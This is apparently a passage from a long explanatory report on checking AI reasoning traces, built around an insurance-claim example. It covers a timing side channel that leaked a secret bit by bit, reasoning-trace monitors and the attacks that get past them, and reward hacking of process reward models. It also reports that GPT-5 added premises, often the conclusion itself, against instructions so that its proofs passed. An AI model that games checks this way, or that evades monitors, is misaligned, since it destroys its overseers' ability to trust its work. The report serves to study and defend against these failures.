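Green tested whether this could reveal a secret that a model had been told not to disclose. He put the secret in an application's instructions and got the model to reason much longer when a given bit was 1 than when it was 0, while giving the same visible answer. Over 80 trials, ten for each bit of a single byte, the amount of reasoning indicated the bits. Response times gave a very similar signal, and an ordinary user can measure them without access to the encrypted block.

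Random variation in length offers only limited protection. If a single measurement gives the right bit 80% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of nine measurements will be right 98% of the time.

Green could not extract the providers' own system prompts this way. He concluded that the models have none when developers use them through the API, though they readily made some up when he asked. The risk is mainly to secrets that an application's developer gives the model. If the insurer's instructions told the assistant to examine certain claimants more closely for fraud, a claimant might learn from an unusually slow reply that she was one of them.

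Tying blocks to their sessions does not stop this leak, because it comes from a genuine block in its proper place. A provider could pad every block to the same length and delay quick answers, but that would make the service slower. The provider would also have to hide the token count, which customers need to understand their bills. Green suggests deciding whether a request is acceptable before the model reasons about it, but admits that this decision often requires reasoning too.

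### Paying for reasoning that nobody can see

An insurer that receives only a summary can't check it against the trace. If the summary doesn't mention the weeping joint, the insurer can't tell whether the summarising model left it out or the assistant never considered it. This is more worrying because summaries can raise people's trust in an assistant.

The customer also has to trust that the provider's bill is accurate. OpenAI charges for hidden reasoning tokens at the same rate as visible output, and Anthropic charges for the full trace even if it returns no summary. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) describes a request with 2,624 reasoning tokens and 326 answer tokens, so the customer could see only about a ninth of the output. At $10 per million output tokens, the launch price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, overstating the reasoning by 20%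 would add about half a cent to that request, or about $5,200 over a million such requests.

The August researchers found no sign of such overcharging. They compared the length of the reasoning they recovered with the number of tokens billed for 120 programming problems per model. The median ratio was 1.00 for all three providers, and between 82% and 89% of traces were within 5% of the billed length. This is good evidence for those problems and models, but customers can't repeat the test because the providers have since fixed the vulnerability.

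*Predictive Auditing* proposes estimating the length of the hidden reasoning without seeing it. This should work best against large overcharges. Two runs on the same claim can differ considerably in length, so a 20% overstatement in a single request would be hard to distinguish from normal variation.

*CoIn* (2025) requires more cooperation from the provider. The provider uses each hidden token's embedding as a numerical fingerprint and builds a hash tree from the fingerprints. It hashes each fingerprint, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash at the top covers them all. The customer keeps the top hash and asks to see a few fingerprints at random. With each one, the provider supplies the neighbouring hashes on the way up, about 12 for a trace of 2,624 tokens. The customer can then confirm that the fingerprint was in the tree from the start, without seeing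 the text of the trace.

A dishonest provider could simply fill the tree with junk, so *CoIn* adds a small neural network that scores how relevant the sampled tokens are to each other and to the answer. If a fraction $f$ of the tokens is fake and the customer samples $n$ of them, the chance of drawing at least one fake is approximately

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

With 10% fakes and 20 samples, the chance of drawing at least one fake is 88%. The network still has to recognise the fake, which should be easy if it is random text and much harder if it is a fifth recalculation of the excess. The hash tree proves that the provider has not changed the list since supplying the top hash. It can't prove that the model produced every token on the list, or that the reasoning needed to be that long.

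Neither method lets the insurer check whether a summary is accurate, because that requires someone to read the trace. A provider could give raw traces to trusted outside evaluators, or it could split each trace into segments and send them to different auditors, so that none sees enough to copy the model's reasoning. Several auditors could judge each segment and vote, which would limit the influence of any dishonest auditor, and a public ledger could record their verdicts.

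Such an audit would probably catch the assistant counting 47 days between 3 and 20 March, because the whole mistake fits in one segment. It would be less reliable when the assistant accepts a forged amendment in one segment and applies it several segments later, because each segment may look reasonable alone. The auditor who receives the segment about the notice period would also see the homeowner's diagnosis unless someone removed it first. The auditors would also need proof that the segments came from the real trace, perhaps a hash that the provider had to publish before it knew which claims they would examine.

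## A second model that checks each step as it is written

An auditor who finds the 47-day miscount in a stored trace is too late to stop the refusal letter. Wang and colleagues built their Reasoning Safety Monitor to catch such mistakes while the assistant is still writing. The monitor is an ordinary language model with a detailed prompt, and it needs no extra training.

### How the monitor works

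As the assistant writes, software splits the trace into steps, at each blank line or after 512 tokens. It sends each new step to the monitor, together with the task and all earlier steps. The monitor reports whether the new step contains an error. If it reports an error, it also gives the type, the exact words at fault, a short explanation and a confidence score. The software then halts the assistant.

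The prompt contains the six error types from Wang and colleagues' definition of reasoning safety, which could look like this in the kitchen claim:

| Error type | Condition it breaks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | Task fidelity | The assistant assesses the burst pipe under the rules for floods |
| Logical fallacy | Inferential validity | "She reported it after 17 days, so the leak lasted 17 days" |
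| Calculation error | Inferential validity | "4,200 minus 500 is 3,600" |
| Reasoning loop | Process integrity | The assistant rechecks the excess again and again |
| Goal deviation | Process integrity | It starts comparing floor tiles and never returns to the claim |
| Premature conclusion | Process integrity | It approves £3,700 with no reasoning at all |

Reasoning models often try out ideas that they later drop, and a strict checker would stop them constantly. Wang and colleagues therefore instruct the monitor to flag guesses and questions only if the trace presents them as settled. For example, the assistant may consider whether this could count as flood damage, but the monitor should object if the assistant concludes that the flood rules apply.

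The monitor must also judge only the newest step. This prevents repeated alarms about the same mistake, but an error the monitor misses may not be checked again. TraceGuard, by contrast, rejects any step that relies on a bad one.

Each check includes all the earlier steps, so the number of tokens the monitor reads rises quickly with the length of the trace. For a trace of 50 steps with 100 tokens each, it would read about 127,500 tokens to check 5,000, not counting the claim and the policy. Wang and colleagues measured delay rather than token use, and found that the monitored model took 14% less time than the unmonitored one on ordinary word problems, probably because the monitor cut some traces short.

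### How well it finds the first bad step

Of the 2,429 annotated traces, those with ordinary mistakes come from tasks on predicting what code will do, logical deduction and arithmetic. The three annotators agreed closely on the location (0.89) and type (0.86) of each first error, where 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues then tested the monitor on 600 of the flawed traces. The monitor, running on Gemini 3 Flash, identified the first bad step in 92% of them and classified the error correctly in 87%.

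They compared it with several other checkers. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM is a model trained to score steps in mathematics. SelfCheck has GPT-4o redo each step and compare the results, and LCM asks GPT-4o to look for factual errors. The table shows how often each found the first bad step, how often it wrongly stopped sound traces from two collections, and how often the BadChain attack still succeeded against DeepSeek-V3.2:

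| Checker | First bad step found | False alarms, ProcessBench | False alarms, BIG-Bench Mistake | BadChain success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 89.0% |
| Reasoning Safety Monitor | 92.0% | 2.1% | 5.8% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 74.3% | 3.6% | 41.1% | 74.5% |
| LCM | 53.5% | 84.5% | 90.5% | 87.0% |
| SelfCheck | 33.1% | 59.1% | 53.5% | 81.0% |

The paper's headline claim is that about 98% of valid reasoning proceeds without interruption. That figure comes from ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions, and on BIG-Bench Mistake it is 94%. The monitor did little harm to accuracy on standard tests. The largest drop was from 85.0% to 82.3%, for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on general knowledge.

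The monitor was equally effective against attacks that waste computation. With it, a small DeepSeek model under the Deadlock attack wrote an average of 52 tokens per question instead of 8,192. In these tests, an interrupted attack counts as a failed one, which is fair in terms of security. But interrupting the attack still leaves the homeowner without a decision, so the insurer would need to restart the assistant or pass her claim to a person.

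The 92% probably overstates how well the monitor would find ordinary mistakes. Its scores for the six error types average exactly to its overall score, which suggests that the test included equal numbers of each type, although Wang and colleagues write that they drew 100 traces from each of six collections. Ordinary mistakes are mostly logical fallacies and calculation errors. The monitor found 95% of the calculation errors but only 77% of the fallacies, so it would find 86% of an even mixture of the two.

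The monitor also had an advantage over the other checkers because its prompt contained the definitions that the annotators had used. Without them, Gemini 3 Flash found the first bad step in only 59% of traces and GPT-5.5 in 73%, down from 90%. The definitions therefore explain some of the monitor's lead, but not all of it, since Qwen3.5-35B scored 89% without them and 90% with them.

Wang and colleagues did not test the monitor without the rule that protects guesses, so it is unclear how much that rule reduces false alarms.

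### Models trained to score steps

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM is a process reward model, an older kind of checker that learns to score each step from labelled examples. Getting the labels is the hard part of building one. Developers use process reward models to train other models and to choose the best of several solutions.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to read a GPT-4 model's solutions to competition mathematics problems and label each step as positive, negative or neutral. The labellers knew the correct final answer but had no worked solution. For most of the project they stopped at the first negative step, partly to allow a simpler comparison with reward models trained only on final results. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. To get more from the labellers' time, the researchers mostly showed them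 solutions that had reached a wrong answer but were rated highly by the current reward model.

The trained model then picked the most promising of 1,860 solutions to each problem, and its choice was correct for 78.2% of problems. On recent school and competition exams, with 100 solutions per problem, its choice was correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final results and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

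Human labels are expensive, so later researchers looked for automatic ones. The usual method has a model continue the solution several times, often eight, from each step and counts how many continuations reach the correct answer. A "hard" label marks the step as right if at least one continuation reaches that answer, while a "soft" label records the proportion that do. Suppose the assistant has wrongly written that the homeowner took 47 days to report the damage, and three of eight continuations recount the days and reach the correct answer, approving £3,700. The hard label for the miscount is "correct" and the soft label is 0.375. Both labels measure the chance of reaching the right answer, not whether the step itself is right.

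Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared three sources of labels:

| Source of labels | Training examples | Correct when choosing from 8 solutions | Error-finding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

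The model trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, with less than a third of the data. The order reverses when the models choose between solutions, but those differences are tiny, and taking the most common answer scored 66.2%, higher than all three. A solution can also reach the right answer through bad steps, and a reward model that accepts such steps loses no points on the selection test. Selection scores are therefore poor evidence that a model can find errors.

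The error-finding score comes from ProcessBench, which asks for the first wrong step or a statement that there is none. If $a_e$ is the accuracy on flawed solutions and $a_c$ the accuracy on sound ones, the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_e\,a_c}{a_e + a_c}$$

On one set of problems, the model trained on human labels found the first error in 48.0% of flawed solutions and approved 90.1% of sound ones. This gave it a combined score of 62.6, on a measure where a checker that approved every solution would score zero.

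Zhang and colleagues then discarded every example for which the judge and the continuations gave different locations for the first error. A model trained on the remaining data, about 40% of the total, matched one trained on all of the judge's labels. They used this filter to develop Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which was still the strongest model overall when *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compared several on ProcessBench. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses no step labels and instead distils a general language model's existing judgement.

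### Combining the scores

Choosing between whole solutions requires one score for each. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores, so that the result estimates the probability that every step is right. Taking the lowest step score instead worked almost as well (77.6% against 78.2%). Multiplying puts long solutions at a disadvantage. If each step is right 98% of the time and the steps are independent, the chance that a 50-step chain is fully right is

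$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

A ten-step chain has an 82% chance, although its individual steps are no better.

Independence is a poor assumption for real work, though. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, examined records of AI agents doing long, multi-step tasks. In software engineering, 3.0% of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong one. If those rates held throughout, about 4.8% of all steps would be wrong. If errors were independent at that average rate, about 9% of 50-step runs would be free of errors. Because the errors cluster in fewer runs, the share would instead be $0.97^{50}$, or about 22%. Stopping an agent at its first mistake is therefore more useful than one would expect from the average error rate alone.

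A step score can also be unreliable in itself. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) has the model estimate both a step's score $\mu$ and a number $\kappa$ that is larger when the model is surer of that score. It then lowers uncertain scores:

$$s = \mu - 0.5\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}$$

A step's score of 0.9 drops to 0.885 if $\kappa$ is 99, and to 0.85 if $\kappa$ is 8. An insurer that prefers a needless check to a missed error would want this reduction.

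### Harder tests of error-finding

ProcessBench consists of mathematics problems, but newer tests cover messier work. *GPRM* (2026) describes one in which the checker must identify both where an error occurred and which part of an agent was responsible. Rahman and colleagues had people mark the first mistake in long agent runs, then asked six large models to find it. The best located it exactly in 26.8% of the software engineering runs and 32.3% of the computer-use runs. GPT-5.5 had found 90% of first errors as Wang and colleagues' monitor, but here it found the first mistake in 21.9% of the software engineering runs and came within three steps of it in 48.7%.

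The models also differed in how readily they raised an alarm. GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the failed software runs, but about two in five of its alarms were false. Claude Opus 4.6 missed two thirds of the failures. All six judges are older than today's best models, which may do better.

Training a checker helped more than using a larger model. Rahman and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter checker, Scout, on 1,904 labelled runs, and it located first mistakes more accurately than the large models did. Using Scout to choose among agents' attempts raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2% on computer tasks and from 75.6% to 78.0% on software tasks.

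Part of the difficulty is that people don't always agree on what counts as the first error. *LeanPRM* (2026), a checker trained on labels from mathematical proof software, flags the first step that lacks a justification. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it makes the solution invalid, so flagging a harmless gap can lower a checker's score there. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that the first step a checker rejects may be where an error becomes visible rather than where it began. For example, the assistant might assume early on that the leak was sudden, which seems reasonable until a later step quotes the plumber's remark that the joint "had been weeping for a while".

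Other errors can't be found by checking each line alone. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), 67.1% of failed mathematics traces contained no false equation. They failed for other reasons, for example because the model had misread the question or chosen the wrong plan. When GPT-5.5 graded advanced proofs for *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), it rejected 95 sound proofs, nearly always because it was too strict, and accepted 112 flawed ones, 51 of which contained an unjustified leap. Failing to notice such leaps is the same weakness that the Reasoning Safety Monitor has with logical fallacies, and Park and colleagues found it in people too when they removed steps from chains of reasoning.

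### How many alarms would be right

As with TraceGuard, most of an accurate monitor's alarms can be false when attacks are rare. Suppose one trace in 1,000 is corrupt, and the monitor catches 95% of these and wrongly stops 2% of the rest. In 100,000 claims it would catch 95 of the 100 corrupt traces and stop 1,998 sound ones. The share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.95}{0.001 \times 0.95 + 0.999 \times 0.02} \approx 0.045$$

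or about 4.5%. With the 5.8% false-alarm rate from BIG-Bench Mistake, it would be 1.6%. Staff who see more than 20 false alarms for every real one may well stop reading them carefully. (Ordinary mistakes are much more common than attacks, so some of the alarms that don't reveal an attack would still be useful.)

Long traces make this worse, because the monitor can raise a false alarm at any step. If it wrongly stops 2% of eight-step solutions, and each step carries the same independent risk, it will wrongly stop about 12% of 50-step solutions.

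The insurer could have the assistant start again after an alarm and involve a person only if the monitor raises a second alarm. If the two alarms were independent, 69% of double alarms would be right, and the monitor would still catch 90% of corrupt traces. But an unusual but honest claim might well set off the monitor twice, so the real share of correct double alarms would be lower than 69%. *Detection Is Not Enough* recommends directly measuring how often the response to an alarm repairs a wrong trace and how often it damages a right one.

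### A jury that had the reference answer

In Li and colleagues' study, a jury of three OpenAI models graded a DeepSeek model's security analyses less accurately than a rule of always answering "correct" would have (42% against 53%), even though it had the reference answer. Li and colleagues repeated the test with two other models' analyses. Adding up all three sets gives this picture:

| Human grade | Jury: incorrect | Jury: partially correct | Jury: correct |
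|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect (34) | 4 | 27 | 3 |
| Partially correct (35) | 3 | 25 | 7 |
| Correct (102) | 18 | 26 | 58 |

The jury gave only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses the right grade, but it graded only 3 of them "correct". A monitor that raised an alarm at any lower grade would therefore have caught the other 31. It would also have stopped 44 of the 102 correct analyses, so more than half of its alarms would have been false.

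In one case, the DeepSeek model argued that a program could write past the end of its memory because null characters inside a string would make it reserve too little space. This can't happen, because the function that measures the string and the functions that copy it all stop at the same null character. All three judges accepted the argument. Stricter instructions that required quotations from the code didn't solve the problem, because the jury then approved almost nothing.

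The test's design explains some of the poor result. Li and colleagues deliberately included a high share of cases that a monitor had got wrong, so the jury's score of 42% does not apply to ordinary analyses. The grading rules also let the jury mark an analysis "incorrect" only if it was wrong about whether a vulnerability existed. The jury therefore could not agree with a human grader who failed an analysis for giving an impossible reason for a real flaw. A jury with models from three companies did better than chance at separating correct analyses from the rest, although one of the three returned few usable votes.

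These choices account for part of the gap between 42% and 92%, and the tasks probably account for more. The Reasoning Safety Monitor had to find a bad step in traces that all contained one, and many of those were school-level problems with a planted step that plainly didn't belong. Li and colleagues' jury had to grade arguments about code that were often plausible and sometimes right. GPT-5.5 fell from 90% on Wang and colleagues' traces to 22% on the software runs, which also suggests that the material matters a great deal, although the procedure differed too, since the judges of the software runs had to find the mistake in a complete run. An insurance claim is probably between the monitor's task and the jury's in difficulty, because the arithmetic is simple but the meaning of "sudden" is harder to settle.

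Li and colleagues expect newer models such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 to make better monitors. They add that once a monitor may be better than the people who grade it, agreement with those people can no longer prove that it works. Someone can check a reported security flaw by running the exploit, but insurers have no equally clean test of whether a settlement was right.

### Whether the checker can be misled

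A checker can miss a mistake that looks reasonable. In one of Lightman and colleagues' examples, two people exchange coloured balls. The reward model accepted a step that counted five ways for the same colour to be passed over and returned. There are ten, because the second person has two balls of that colour when choosing which to return.

The problem gets worse when reasoning is deliberately altered or optimized to score well. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) found that process reward models did not consistently detect changes that made the reasoning wrong. When the researchers trained models to earn high step scores, the scores became nearly perfect while accuracy stagnated, and 43% of the gain in score came from style. The paper calls the reward models "fluency detectors". In *EST-PRM* (2026), adding redundant steps or reordering independent ones changed the scores but not the correctness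 of the reasoning.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects to using a learned judge because developers then have to trust another model that is opaque and can be gamed. It proposes fixed, programmed checks for each step instead. These are more dependable where someone can write them, but a check for whether a leak was sudden is hard to write. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) keeps the learned judge and trains it against an adversary model that turns correct steps into convincing wrong ones. This should make the judge harder to fool with the kinds of errors the adversary finds.

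Wang and colleagues assume that attackers cannot tamper with the monitor, but attackers can still influence it indirectly through the effect of their text on the trace it reads. The attacks in the study were designed to mislead the assistant without accounting for the monitor, so the 0.5% success rate is weak evidence of how an attacker who knows about the monitor would fare. An attacker that could adapt got past the better version of TraceGuard in 27% of runs.

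An insurer could guard against forged policy terms by filling the monitor's separate field for background material with the policy from its own records, instead of the version in the claimant's file. A forged amendment that waives the excess would then contradict the text the monitor checks against. The monitor would still miss a false date in the plumber's report, because the insurer has no copy of its own to compare it with.

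## Translating reasoning into logic and checking it with a solver

A learned checker can accept a bad reasoning step because it reads like a good one. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of formulas can all be true together, avoids this problem because it takes only formulas as input. But reasoning traces are prose, so they have to be translated into formulas first, which most current systems do with another language model.

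### The test

Premises entail a statement if it cannot be false while they are all true. To check whether a step $\varphi$ follows from premises $\Gamma$, the solver adds the step's negation and looks for a situation that makes everything true:

$$\Gamma \models \varphi \quad \text{exactly when} \quad \Gamma \cup \{\neg\varphi\} \text{ cannot all be true}$$

If the solver finds a situation in which the premises hold but the step is false, that situation is a counterexample. *SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) passes the counterexample back to the model to help it repair the step.

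A second run, with $\varphi$ in place of $\neg\varphi$, shows whether the step contradicts the premises. If both runs find a possible situation, the premises leave the question open and the step needs a further premise. (If neither does, the premises contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a checker also has to make sure that its premises are consistent.)

Consider a new claim under a simpler policy than the one for the kitchen floor. This policy pays for sudden damage that the customer reports within 30 days, unless wear caused it. The assistant's trace notes that a pipe burst and that the customer reported it after 18 days, then concludes that the claim is payable. Let $S$ mean that the damage was sudden, $d$ the number of days before the report, $W$ that wear caused the damage, and $P$ that the claim is payable. The rule for paying is

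$$(S \land d \le 30 \land \neg W) \rightarrow P$$

and the trace supplies $S$ and $d = 18$. The solver now looks for a situation in which all this is true but $P$ is false, and it finds one by making $W$ true. An old, corroded pipe could have burst suddenly, and the customer could have reported it in time, without the insurer owing anything. The solver also finds a situation in which $P$ is true, so the conclusion does not contradict the policy. It is unsupported because the trace has not ruled out wear.

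If the plumber reported that frost split a new pipe, the checker can add $\neg W$, which removes the counterexample, and the conclusion follows. Catching missing steps automatically is useful because readers in Park and colleagues' study noticed them much less often than contradictions.

### How VeriCoT checks a trace

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, apply this test to every step of a trace. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the translator and a solver called Z3, which handles arithmetic as well as logic. For each step, the procedure is as follows:

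1. The language model translates the step into a formula. It reuses the names it has already defined and adds new ones if it needs them. If it keeps failing, it marks the step "untranslatable".
2. Z3 checks whether the formula contradicts what the checker has already accepted. If so, the step is a "contradiction".
3. Z3 checks whether the formula follows from what the checker has already accepted. If so, the checker accepts it and moves on.
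4. If the formula neither follows nor contradicts, the model looks for supporting premises in the question, the source documents or common sense, and translates those too. The checker drops any that conflict with earlier statements.
5. Z3 repeats the test with the new premises. If the step still doesn't follow, it is "ungrounded".

A trace passes if every step follows. The checker also lists the premises a reader would have to accept. A second model can judge whether each premise comes from the source or is reasonable common sense. If a trace fails, the original model gets the errors and tries again.

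In the paper's example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and a child qualifies for a benefit if they are under 21 and live with a parent. The trace includes the claim that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. The text doesn't relate age to year of birth, so the model adds the common-sense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. In the trace, the rule is then misstated as covering children aged 18 or younger. The solver correctly accepts this because the real rule also covers those children.

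Feng and colleagues write that the checker would have reported a contradiction if the trace had put Charlie at 15 or younger. By their own definitions, it would have classed the step as ungrounded, because the premise sets only an upper limit of 18, which a 14-year-old also satisfies. The trace fails either way, but the mistake shows that even experts can misjudge what a short formula implies.

### How much it can check

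Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on three datasets: ProofWriter, which has small artificial sets of facts and rules; BioASQ, which asks biomedical questions about research abstracts; and SARA, which applies American tax law to short cases. What they call precision is the share of passed traces with the right final answer. The last column below follows from their figures:

| Dataset | Questions | Traces that passed | Right answers, passed traces | Right answers, other traces |
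|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 400 | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 340 | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
| SARA | 367 | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

Coverage is the most obvious limitation. On tax law, the closest of the three to insurance, VeriCoT passed about 15% of traces, although the model answered 80% of the questions correctly. The other methods passed at most 6.8%. Without the search for premises, VeriCoT passed only 0.6%, which suggests that ordinary reasoning nearly always leaves some premises unstated.

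Feng and colleagues describe a pass as a strong predictor of a correct answer. That is true for ProofWriter, but the evidence is much weaker for BioASQ and SARA. Only about 86 and 56 traces passed on those datasets, so the gaps of four and eight points could easily be due to chance.

Some of the failures are informative. One biomedical trace included an argument that certain channels in cell membranes could deliver large drug molecules. According to its premises, the channels could pass molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass), but the drug molecules were above that limit. The solver reported the contradiction, which a reader could easily have missed.

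### Repairing a trace until it passes

After one round of feedback from the solver, pass rates rose to 60.1% on ProofWriter, 33.4% on BioASQ and 25.2% on SARA. Accuracy hardly changed, falling from 75.8% to 74.1% on ProofWriter and rising by 0.6 points on BioASQ and 1.4 points on SARA. The feedback mostly led the model to write its reasoning in a form that the checker could accept, which makes the argument easier to inspect but not much more likely to be right.

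Repairing a trace can also remove something useful. In one tax trace, the model noted that an employer's American status might have "jurisdictional implications", and VeriCoT rejected the step because its logic can't express a mere possibility. The model deleted the remark and the trace passed. Feng and colleagues present this as a successful repair, since the conclusion didn't depend on the remark. But in an insurance claim, "the joint may have been leaking for some time" is also a mere possibility, and a claims manager needs to see it. An insurer should keep the first version of every trace and send doubts that the logic can't express to a person.

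### When the translation is wrong

Suppose the plumber's report says that the pipe burst because it was worn out, but the translator drops the wear clause from the policy:

$$(S \land d \le 30) \rightarrow P$$

With $S$ and $d = 18$, no situation makes $P$ false, so the solver certifies that the claim is payable. That conclusion is correct under the rule the solver received, but under the actual policy the claim is not payable.

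The correct rule can lead to the same wrong answer if the model invents a premise. VeriCoT prompts the model for premises that would support the step, and the model could supply "a burst pipe is not the result of wear," which sounds like common sense. The judging model is meant to catch such inventions, but it can also make mistakes. It accepted 83.9% of the common-sense premises on tax law. A stricter check for insurance would allow common-sense premises about calendars and arithmetic but require a document for any fact about the damage.

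Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, independently tested how often valid proofs rest on bad translations. They gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 logic problems in English and had them write the premises and a proof in Lean, a language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step is correct. Their classification of errors includes dropped conditions, like the missing wear clause.

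When models translated a problem into logic and proved the conclusion in a single step, the researchers found no systematic cheating. Between 94% and 98% of the models' definite answers were right, and the models usually reported uncertainty when they couldn't find a proof. The results were worse when the models had to finalize the translation before proving the conclusion. GPT-5 added premises at the proof stage in 107 of 909 runs, despite instructions not to. In 59 of the 105 cases the researchers classified, the added premise was the conclusion itself.

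Software can catch this by comparing the two versions. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the premises at the second stage, but it sometimes mistranslated them at the first. In one problem, the premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion was that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The conclusion depends on an unstated premise, that those Olympics took place in Tokyo. DeepSeek-R1 translated both sentences into the same formula, which made the proof trivial, and a judge running on Claude Opus 4.5 missed the error. Kim and colleagues do not know how many other mistranslations went undetected.

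There are several ways to look for translation errors. Cui and colleagues have a model translate a trace twice, separately, and compare the results. If a step appears to fail but a small rewording consistent with the text makes the failure disappear, they attribute the failure to the translation. This should catch a wear clause that is missing from only one version, but the model may misread a policy the same way both times. *FOL-Proof* (2026) relies less on language models. It uses fixed linguistic rules to derive the permissible readings of a sentence, and a solver then checks whether the translation is equivalent to one of them. *LEANGUARD* (2026) cites another approach, a learned verifier for wrong translations that leave the solver's verdict unchanged. Such errors are easy to miss because the result can still be correct, as it would have been without the wear clause if the pipe in the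 example had been new.

### Checking steps in Lean

Lean can express much more mathematics than the logic in VeriCoT, but proofs in it are harder to find. *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to turn each step of a mathematical solution into a Lean statement that would be true if the step was sound. A second model then tried up to 16 times to prove the statement. Each step ended in one of four states: no check needed, translation failed, proved, or not proved.

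The prover succeeded on 81.2% of 30,809 such statements. The other 18.8% are hard to interpret because the step or its translation may be wrong, or the prover may have failed to find a proof that exists. A failed proof search doesn't produce a counterexample, so it gives the model much less information than Z3's answer about the worn pipe.

Because of this uncertainty, Liu and colleagues feed the sequence of states into a small neural network that scores the whole solution. When the network chose among five Llama 3.1 solutions to each competition problem, its choice was right 55.1% of the time. A learned step scorer was right 58.1% of the time, and the two combined were right 60.0% of the time. The individual proofs are certain, but the final score is a statistical estimate, and computing it takes roughly four to eight times as many model queries as learned step scoring.

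*HERMES* (2025) adds a check on the translation. A model turns the Lean statement back into English and judges whether it still means the same as the original step. If the wear clause were missing, the English version would read "the policy pays for sudden damage reported within 30 days", and a careful judge should reject the translation. But the outcome then depends on a model's reading again.

A model that writes its proof directly in Lean avoids most of the translation problem. As *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes, Lean checks each step by fixed rules, so a step without an error is sound even if the whole proof later fails. Only the theorem itself has to match what people meant. This suits mathematics well, but an insurance file is written in English and would still have to be translated into logic.

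### VeryTrace

*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) translates a reasoning trace into a small programming language with four kinds of step: compute, assume, deduce and conclude. Ordinary software reruns the calculations, checks that no step relies on a later one, and tests any constraint that can be written as an expression, such as $d \le 30$. A language model judges whatever the software cannot check, one step at a time.

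A translator that has read the trace might leave out a constraint that the trace violates, so Zhong and colleagues' system first has a model list the facts, assumptions and constraints from the problem alone. In the insurance example, that list would include the wear clause that the trace ignores. This two-stage method raised success on robot planning from 88.4% to 94.7% and solved one more of 30 competition problems, but it did slightly worse on questions about family relationships.

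The trace could still pass by assuming the missing premise, because the translator is instructed to add any assumptions the trace makes, and the checker tests only whether they are consistent with the problem. "Wear did not cause the damage" is consistent with any file that doesn't mention wear. A strict entailment test would have required evidence for that premise.

The gains were large for a Qwen reasoning model with up to five rounds of repair, but so were those of a much simpler method, CoVe, in which the model writes questions to check its own answer:

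| Task | Model alone | CoVe | VeryTrace | Calculation checks done by software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 83.3% | 86.7% | 90.0% | 80.7% |
| Robot planning | 60.3% | 70.0% | 89.3% | 62–71% |
| Family relationships | 36.0% | 70.3% | 70.0% | 2.8% |

VeryTrace had a clear advantage on planning tasks, where software could do much of the checking, but none on family relationship tasks, where a language model did nearly all of it. On a separate set of school mathematics solutions, the checker accepted 9.7% of the flawed solutions and rejected 11.4% of the sound ones.

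Zhong and colleagues also had a model rate the translations from 1 to 10. The average rating was 7.72 when the checker reached the right verdict and 7.55 when it reached the wrong one. They conclude that translation quality is directly associated with verification performance, but a difference this small would hardly help anyone decide which verdicts to trust.

Wang and colleagues point out that checkers of this kind assume errors are honest mistakes. An attacker could exploit that assumption. VeriCoT's judge checks whether a premise comes from the source text, so it would accept the forged policy amendment if VeriCoT received it as part of the plumber's invoice.

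### Amazon's checks for company policies

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells a product that handles the rules differently. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, it uses formal logic to compare a model's responses with a policy the customer defines. It checks what the application tells people, so an insurer that also wanted to check the trace would need something like VeriCoT.

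The customer uploads a document. According to AWS, the system then breaks it into small units, translates them into logic, validates the translations and combines them into one model. People can then read and edit the rules and variables. VeriCoT translates the relevant rules again for each trace, but with the AWS system the insurer translates its policy once and can have an underwriter check the rules for the wear clause before any claim arrives. If only the insurer can edit the policy, a forged amendment in an invoice can't become a rule.

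Underwriters don't usually read logic, so the service can generate test questions in ordinary language, a feature introduced in AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025). A question about a worn pipe would expose the missing clause, if the tests included one. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) states that the quality of the results still depends on how well the customer has defined the policy.

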